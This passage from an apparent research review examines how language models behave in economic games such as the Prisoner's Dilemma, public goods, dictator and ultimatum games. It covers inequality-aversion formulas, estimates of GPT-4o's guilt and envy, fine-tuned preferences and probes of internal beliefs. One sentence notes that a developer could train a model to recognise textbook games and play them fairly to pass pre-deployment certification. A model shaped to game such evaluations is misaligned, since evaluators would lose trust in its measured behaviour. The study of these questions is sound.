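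Some explanations suggest a mistake instead. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest contributor in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, wrote that contributing 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". It also wrote that others might reward it, but its main argument was wrong because, with all seven players in one group, each contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor. General concern for others is an unlikely explanation, since the model rarely cooperated in Affonso's dilemmas.

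Traces can also reveal self-interest behind cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* used another model to classify the reasons in players' traces. These reasons often concerned the player's own payoff but rarely the total for both players, even as cooperation rose. However, the prompts instructed players to maximise their own points.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) checks whether GPT-4o's written reasons change along with its actions. GPT-4o played a "king" sharing a common resource with "peasants". In round 11, it still justified restraint by citing long-term sustainability. In the twelfth and last round, it took much more, and the peasants' written reasons also shifted from sustainability to that round's payoff. This shift in both actions and reasons suggests that the earlier restraint was strategic, but it does not prove that the written reasons caused the choices.

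De Melo and colleagues warn that their models' explanations may be after-the-fact rationalisations. In their published examples, Sonnet 4.6's stated reason for cooperating was to establish a mutually beneficial pattern. Those examples come from intermediate rounds, and that reason no longer applies in the last round.

The way researchers classify traces can also mislead. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) searched 8,807 private traces for phrases that might signal intent to withhold help. A phrase such as "wait for response" could mean deliberate delay or a pending request, so the researchers added a stricter measure that ignored such phrases.

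Researchers could test whether a stated reason affects a model's choice by editing the reasoning trace. They could remove the passage about fairness and let the model continue from there. If the model then switched to defection, that would suggest the passage had contributed to its choice to cooperate. If it still cooperated, the cause would probably be something else.

### How sensible choices lower everyone's earnings

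In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a player who keeps 100 points instead of contributing them gains 50, and each of the other three players loses 50. If all four keep their points, each ends with 100 instead of 200.

Li and Shirado had groups of GPT-4o, o1 or both play ten rounds of this game. They report average earnings of 3,932 points for groups of GPT-4o and 740 for groups of o1. These figures appear to be how much more each group earned than if its players had kept all their points, because each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total and ten rounds allow 40 contributions, for a maximum gain of 4,000. Including the points they received each round, each GPT-4o player would have ended with about 1,983 points and each o1 player with 1,185.

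In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o contributed less over time, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below 50%, although o1 became somewhat more cooperative.

Keeping the points was not clearly the best choice once the game was repeated. Suppose all four players used a grim trigger, contributing until someone defected and never again after that. Contributing would earn each of them 200 points per round, while a defector would earn 250 once and then 100 per round. Contributing is therefore at least as good when the chance of another round is one third or more. The players knew only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 may have been too short-sighted rather than too selfish.

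*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that reasoning lowered the earnings of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B only when players could not see past rounds. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without visible history, the model earned about 188 points without reasoning and 117 with it. When it could see at least one previous round, it earned 200 with or without reasoning. A player who cannot see what its partner did cannot reward cooperation or punish defection, so each round is much like a one-shot game.

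Punishment can also cost a group more tokens than it brings in. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, o3-mini at high reasoning effort contributed more than any other reasoning model but earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each player would get if nobody contributed. Its contributions should have raised earnings to about 47.5 tokens. Punishment probably explains the loss, because each punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, while rewards only move tokens between players.

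Reasoning models can sometimes avoid these losses by talking to each other. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that reasoning models never cooperated until they could exchange non-binding messages, and then they coordinated perfectly. The messages changed neither the payoffs nor the models' training, so they probably worked by changing what each player expected the others to do.

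## Measuring social preferences apart from beliefs and errors

Economists separate preferences from beliefs and mistakes by writing a formula for what a player might want, working out what that player would do under different beliefs, and looking for the version that best fits many choices.

### A formula for disliking inequality

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for players who want points but dislike unequal outcomes. The utility of an outcome, meaning how much the player values it, is:

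utility = own points − α × (points behind the partner) − β × (points ahead of the partner)

Only one of the last two terms can apply to a given outcome. Economists often call α envy and β guilt. Bauer and colleagues used the same formula for GPT-4, writing ρ for β and σ for −α.

The table applies the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Outcome | Player's points | Partner's points | Utility | Utility if α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 |
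|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 − 5β | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the player cooperates | 0 | 5 | −5α | −2.5 |

If the player in the last column thinks that the partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p − 2.5(1 − p) and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when p is 0.78 or more. For any α and β, the condition is:

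p × (5β − 2) ≥ (1 − p) × (1 + 5α)

If β is below 0.4, the left side is never positive, so a player with any ordinary amount of envy defects whatever it expects its partner to do. A player with β = 0.6 also defects if it thinks its partner has only a 70% chance of cooperating, which is the same choice a player who cares only about its own points would make.

Even if we knew the exact belief at which a player switches, we could not infer its preferences from that alone, because a player with no envy and a β of about 0.46 also switches at 0.78.

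*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. A player with these values would never cooperate in this game, but a third to a half of people cooperate in similar games. Either people differ greatly from the average, or the formula leaves out some of their motives.

### Choices that do not depend on beliefs

In a dictator game, the player's choice doesn't depend on beliefs about the recipient's move, because the recipient has none. Suppose a player with β = 0.6 divides 100 points. Keeping everything leaves it 100 points ahead, for a utility of 100 − 60 = 40. Giving 25 leaves it 50 points ahead, for a utility of 75 − 30 = 45, and giving 50 yields 50. Giving more than half would reduce its own points and put it behind, so it splits the points equally.

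Each point given lowers the player's payoff by one point and narrows the gap by two. A player with β above 0.5 therefore does best by giving half, and one with β below 0.5 does best by giving nothing. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) notes, as a limitation, that formulas linear in money allow only gifts of zero or half. OpenAI's o1 gave 42% on average, which the formula can produce only as an average of gifts of zero and gifts of half.

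An equal split also shows only that β exceeds 0.5, and a model that has learned to answer "half each" to any question about sharing would make the same choice. A researcher can separate the preference from the habit by making giving less efficient. If the recipient gets only a third of each point given, giving is worthwhile only if β is above 0.75. A player with β = 0.6 should then keep everything, while a model with the habit would still give.

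In the ultimatum game, the responder's decision also doesn't depend on beliefs. A responder with α = 0.5 rejects any offer below 25% of the sum, because being so far behind is worse than getting nothing. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimates guilt from proposers' average offers, which depend partly on what they think responders will accept, so a model that expects people to reject low offers could be measured as guilty. *LLM economicus?* (2024) also used the ultimatum game and found more guilt and less envy in language models than in people, but the guilt result could likewise reflect expected rejections.

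### Allowing for noise

Players do not always choose the option with the highest utility. Economists usually model this by adding a random component to each option's utility, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) does for language models. In the most common version, the logit model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(utility/λ). When λ is small, the player nearly always picks the best option, and as λ grows, its choices become close to random.

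Researchers estimate α, β and λ by maximum likelihood. For each set of values they try, they calculate the probability of every observed choice and multiply these probabilities together. They keep the set that gives the largest product.

Estimating β and λ requires choices from several games. Suppose a player knows that its partner has cooperated and returns the cooperation in eight of ten dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A β of 0.54 with a λ of 0.5 fits this rate perfectly, and so does a β of 0.68 with a λ of 1. Games with other payoffs can separate the two explanations, because guilt and noise affect the cooperation rate differently when payoffs change.

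This kind of noise covers only random mistakes. If a model always chooses the option listed first, and that option is to cooperate, the fitted β will include the effect of the order. Researchers therefore have to vary the options' labels and order before fitting the formula.

### GPT-4o's estimated preferences

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026, first released in July 2025) estimated GPT-4o's preferences in this way. The GPT-4o results that Chen and colleagues summarised come from this study. GPT-4o played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs. In 50 sessions, it gave its choices in both roles and estimated how likely others were to make the same choices. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

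The table shows its average choices and beliefs in the dilemmas, along with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger.

| Cooperation | GPT-4o's choices | GPT-4o's beliefs about others | People's choices | People's beliefs about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When moving first | 97% | 53% | 30% | 33% |
| After the partner cooperated | 98% | 67% | 31% | 28% |
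| After the partner defected | 2% | 33% | 6% | 11% |

A player can be more cooperative than it expects others to be without contradicting itself, although Lu and colleagues call this gap between GPT-4o's choices and beliefs an inconsistency. A more informative test is whether the choices make sense given the beliefs. On GPT-4o's average beliefs, cooperating first would earn more points than defecting in three of the six dilemmas, so even a selfish player with these beliefs would often cooperate first. Beliefs can't explain why GPT-4o returned cooperation, because by then it knew its partner's move.

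Beliefs also matter in the ultimatum games, where GPT-4o proposed an equal split 96% of the time. In the most unequal version, the proposer could offer 15 points and keep 85, and a refusal left each player with 10. GPT-4o predicted that 36% of people would accept this offer, but 81% did. At the predicted rate, the unequal offer would earn the proposer about 37 points on average, compared with 50 for an equal split.

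The formula in this study has an extra term for Kantian morality, the idea of acting as one would want everyone to act:

utility = (1 − κ) × (expected own points) + κ × (own points if the partner used the same strategy) − α × (expected points behind) − β × (expected points ahead)

Beliefs about whether a partner will cooperate affect guilty and Kantian players in opposite ways. In the simultaneous dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a guilty player cooperates only if it is confident enough that its partner will. A Kantian player with κ = 0.4 and no guilt or envy, who has to pick one action, cooperates only if it believes its partner has at most a one-in-three chance of cooperating. This is because the value it places on everyone cooperating doesn't depend on what its partner does, but it gains more by defecting against a cooperator.

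Lu and colleagues estimated a β of 0.61 for GPT-4o, about two and a half times the human value of 0.24. Its α (0.04) and κ (0.05) were both lower than in people. Its choices were also much less random, with a λ of 1.77 compared with 7.19 for people. If one option had 5 points more utility than the other, GPT-4o would choose it about 94% of the time and people about 67%.

### How far to trust the estimates

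Chen and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's steady cooperation across payoffs as a sign that it was "nice but naïve", but its estimated β of 0.61 predicts the same steadiness in these games. A player who returns cooperation gives up T − R points and avoids a lead of T − S, so it cooperates when β is at least (T − R)/(T − S). This threshold is below 0.5 whenever mutual cooperation gives the largest joint total, as it does in five of the six dilemmas. In the sixth, with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, the threshold is 0.56, still below GPT-4o's estimated β.

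GPT-4o returned cooperation 90% of the time in that exceptional game, even though doing so lowers the joint total from 100 to 90. This fits a dislike of inequality better than a wish to maximise the total, but it also fits a fixed rule of cooperating with cooperators, which the authors consider plausible. A dilemma with a threshold well above 0.61 would distinguish the fixed rule from a dislike of inequality, because only a player following the rule should still cooperate.

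Lu and colleagues also raised the value of a point from $0.50 to $50 and $5,000, and the results did not change. This is a weaker test, because multiplying all payoffs by the same number never changes which option the formula ranks highest.

The estimate of β is more secure than the other two. A summary by Chen and colleagues, which shares three authors with the study, gives 0.67 for β, 0.18 for α and a κ indistinguishable from zero. On these figures GPT-4o is about as envious as people are, whereas on the study's estimates it is hardly envious at all.

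The instructions affect the result too. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the exact instructions from the human experiment, it kept cooperating even after its partner defected. No player with a positive α would do that on purpose, because the player would lose points and fall further behind. The published margins of error account for chance variation between sessions but not for changes in the prompt.

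OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly cooperated in the same games, although they accepted offers as responders. They also expected little cooperation from others.

### Training a known preference

Lu and colleagues then used SFT to give GPT-4o preferences they had chosen. They trained a rational version to maximise its own expected points and a moral version to have a κ of 0.5 and no guilt or envy. This let them compare the intended preferences with those they measured afterwards.

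Each version learned from 400 worked examples based on the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs. The examples all used the average beliefs of the people in the earlier experiment, who put the other player's chance of cooperating at 33% when moving first, 28% in response to cooperation and 11% after a defection.

In one example for the rational version, T is 90, R is 81, P is 38 and S is 34. Defecting as second player earns more whatever the first player does (90 instead of 81, or 38 instead of 34). As first player, cooperating earns an average of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points, and defecting earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. The correct answer is therefore to cooperate as first player and defect as second. In 80% of the examples, the researchers chose payoffs so that the intended preference led to a different strategy than alternatives such as altruism.

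The table compares the estimates with the intended values.

| | α (envy) | β (guilt) | κ (Kantian morality) | λ (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| Rational version | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.53 |
| Rational version, intended | 0 | 0 | 0 | not set |
| Moral version | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| Moral version, intended | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | not set |

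Training reduced guilt in both versions and brought the moral version's κ close to its target. But the rational version's κ moved away from zero, and β remained substantial in both. The training may have been incomplete, or the estimates may be inaccurate. Applying the same calculation to simulated players with known preferences would show how much of the mismatch comes from estimation.

The rational version's choices suggest that it learned specific answers more than a goal. In the dilemmas, it correctly never returned cooperation, but it always cooperated when it moved first. By its own stated beliefs, defecting first would have earned it more in all six games. The researchers suspect that too many of their examples gave cooperating first as the right answer.

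The preference also transferred poorly to the other games. The rational version returned money in 55% of trust games, which a selfish player would never do. In the ultimatum game, it always refused 15 points, even though refusing left it with only 10.

The moral version returned cooperation every time in five of the dilemmas, but only 32% of the time with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10. That exception makes sense for a Kantian player, because if everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, they would average 50 points, more than the 45 from always cooperating. In the ultimatum game, however, the researchers expect a Kantian player to offer an unequal split and accept any offer. The moral version always offered an equal split and accepted unequal ones only 49% of the time.

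The researchers also had pairs of agents repeatedly set prices as rival sellers. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. When the prompt encouraged long-run profit, average prices were 1.84 for GPT-4o, 1.73 for the rational version and 1.64 for the moral version. GPT-4o's apparent guilt towards a partner therefore did not stop it from charging customers well above the competitive price.

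Lu and colleagues interpret the moral version's low prices as Kantian, but under their formula a higher κ should raise prices, because a seller who imagines its rival charging the same price earns most at the monopoly price. The low prices would make sense for a seller who cared about customers, but the formula doesn't include customers' interests.

These experiments don't reveal where GPT-4o's original guilt came from, because GPT-4o had already gone through RLHF.

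Chen and colleagues propose using such estimates to certify models before deployment. Because a developer could train a model to recognise textbook games and play them fairly, they would test it with new payoffs and stories. They also require the estimates to predict behaviour in new settings, because a simple formula can summarise any set of choices.

### When generosity does not carry over

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether preferences measured in simple tasks predict play in games. They used Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models answered 15 sets of questions, most of them about dividing money or paying to help the environment. They also played a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss and a game about a shared resource.

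The prompt told the model the exact rule its partner would follow, so the model didn't have to guess how the partner would play. The researchers also allowed for several kinds of imperfect play: valuing later rounds less, looking only one round ahead, repeating the previous action, choosing at random, and weighing the options imprecisely. Otherwise, a model that failed to plan could look selfish.

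When the prompt gave the models no preferences, their answers about dividing money implied that they valued their own and the other player's points about equally, but in all three games the estimated weight on the partner's points was close to zero. Apart from any concern for the environment, a player with equal weights would contribute everything in the public goods game, because every contribution raises the total. Muse and Qwen instead earned a lot for themselves and left their partners with little.

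Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their answers about dividing money predicted. The models also knew their partners' rules, so a mistaken belief is unlikely. A dictator game may therefore measure how a model answers questions about sharing, and not necessarily how it behaves when it plays for points.

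Abels and colleagues estimated that dislike of inequality was near zero in both parts of their study, whereas Lu and colleagues estimated high guilt for GPT-4o. But they used different formulas. Abels and colleagues estimated concern for the partner's points separately from dislike of a gap, and penalised being ahead and behind equally. Lu and colleagues had no separate term for altruism, so a wish to help the partner could have raised their estimate of guilt.

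The models' priorities changed readily when the prompt described a personality. In the games, the estimated share of concern for the partner averaged 0.05 when the models were told to care only about their own material payoff and 0.93 when they were told to care only about the partner's. Across 23 personalities, the correlation between instructed and estimated preferences was 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. By contrast, GPT-4o still cooperated a great deal when Lu and colleagues told it to be purely self-interested. The newer models may follow such instructions better, but the prompts and games also differed.

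Other estimates show why a good fit is not enough. *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026) estimated dislike of inequality from allocation choices, but Lu and colleagues report that the estimates were sensitive to wording. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), formulas fitted to seven models predicted 94.4% of new choices between pairs of outcomes, but the new choices were of the same type as those used for fitting. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) recommends checking that a formula predicts a model's choices before interpreting it.

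Attitudes to risk can also distort the estimates. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested was risk-averse, though to different degrees. A risk-averse sender in the trust game passes on less, which could look like distrust or a lack of concern for the receiver.

### Beliefs that do not guide actions

Asking a model what it expects may not reveal the information it has. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes, which are simple statistical models, on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The probes predicted hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's strategy in repeated games or its card in a version of poker. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs.

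The models often failed to act on this information. Choosing the best action according to the probes' predictions would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Adding these predictions to the prompt did not consistently help, partly because the models were biased toward certain action letters. So a model may cooperate against its interests because it fails to use the information it has when choosing, even if it gives no weight to its partner's payoff.

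Sobotka and colleagues found similar problems in base models, so these problems can arise without post-training. Their probes are limited, however, because they may find information in a network that the network does not use.

A sensible choice doesn't prove that a model's belief is correct, either. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model identified a randomly playing opponent only 26% of the time but chose the best action 87% of the time, because it tended to defect when uncertain and defecting was the best action against that opponent. Correct beliefs mattered more when cooperating was the best response. Against tit-for-tat, the model misidentified its opponent in almost half of the rounds, but learned to cooperate when it identified the opponent correctly.

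### A combined test

One experiment could separate a trained value from other explanations by varying six features of the same choice. The base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of one model would each play both roles in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| What changes | Trained value | Reaction to words | Wrong belief | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
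| Training stage, from SFT to preference tuning | Cooperation changes with neutral and moral labels | Cooperation changes only with moral labels | Stated beliefs change too | Accuracy on simple payoff questions changes too |
| Labels, from neutral to moral | Little change | Large change | Little change if beliefs stay the same | Choices follow a letter or position |
| Goal, from none to maximising own points | Some cooperation remains, or it stops because the model obeys | Choices still depend on the labels | The model cooperates only if its beliefs make it profitable | The model cannot tell which action earns more |
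| Cost of cooperating, from low to high | Cooperation stops near the β found in other games | Little change | Choices switch when the stated belief makes defecting pay | No consistent pattern |
| Partner's move, from unknown to known | The model still returns cooperation | Choices still follow the labels | Cooperation that depended on the belief stops | The model still picks the worse action for its goal |
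| Timing, from an early round to an announced last round | The model still returns cooperation | Choices still follow the labels | Cooperation meant to encourage the partner stops | The model overlooks that no rounds follow |

No single row is decisive. A model might stop cooperating when told to maximise its points because it has no concern for its partner, or because it puts obeying the instruction above that concern. If preference tuning increases cooperation only when moral labels are present, training has taught the model to react to words, not to care about its partner's points. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports such sensitivity to context in a dictator game, where models with thinking turned on gave more when researchers induced sadness, although the money at stake was the same.

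Multiplying all the stakes by 10, 100 or 1,000, as some prompts in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) do, is not enough, because the payoffs have to change relative to each other. Raising T from 5 to 10 while leaving the other payoffs at 3, 1 and 0 is a better test. A player who knows that its partner has cooperated then needs a β of at least 0.7 to cooperate too, up from 0.4. A player with β = 0.6 should switch to defecting, while one that follows a fixed rule should not. Base models whose contributions barely respond to payoffs would also fail this test, even if they seem cooperative.

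The experiment should also include a harmony game, where defecting would suggest a mistake or a reaction to a label. Researchers should ask the model about its beliefs in separate conversations, because writing down an expectation could affect its next choice.

Three checkpoints, two sets of labels, three goals (none, own points and joint points), three sets of payoffs and two kinds of round make 108 conditions. With 50 answers per condition in each of the two roles, testing one lineage would take 10,800 choices, far fewer than the 826,990 decisions in Affonso's study.

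Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Liu and colleagues varied training stage, payoffs and the last round, but always told the models to maximise their points and did not compare neutral with moral labels. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the labels and payoffs, but tested only tuned models. Shapira and colleagues described different motives to base and tuned models, but measured how well the models predicted people, not how the models themselves played. Abels and colleagues combined known partners with different goals, payoffs and final rounds, but tested only finished models. Sobotka and colleagues studied beliefs and actions in base and tuned models, but did not isolate preference tuning.

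None of these experiments compares SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints under both neutral and moral labels, or with and without a stated goal. None measures whether preference tuning changes cooperation when the model's beliefs are held fixed. A small test could start with a second mover that already knows its partner has cooperated. Comparing the two checkpoints under both sets of labels, in an announced last round with no stated goal, would take only four conditions.
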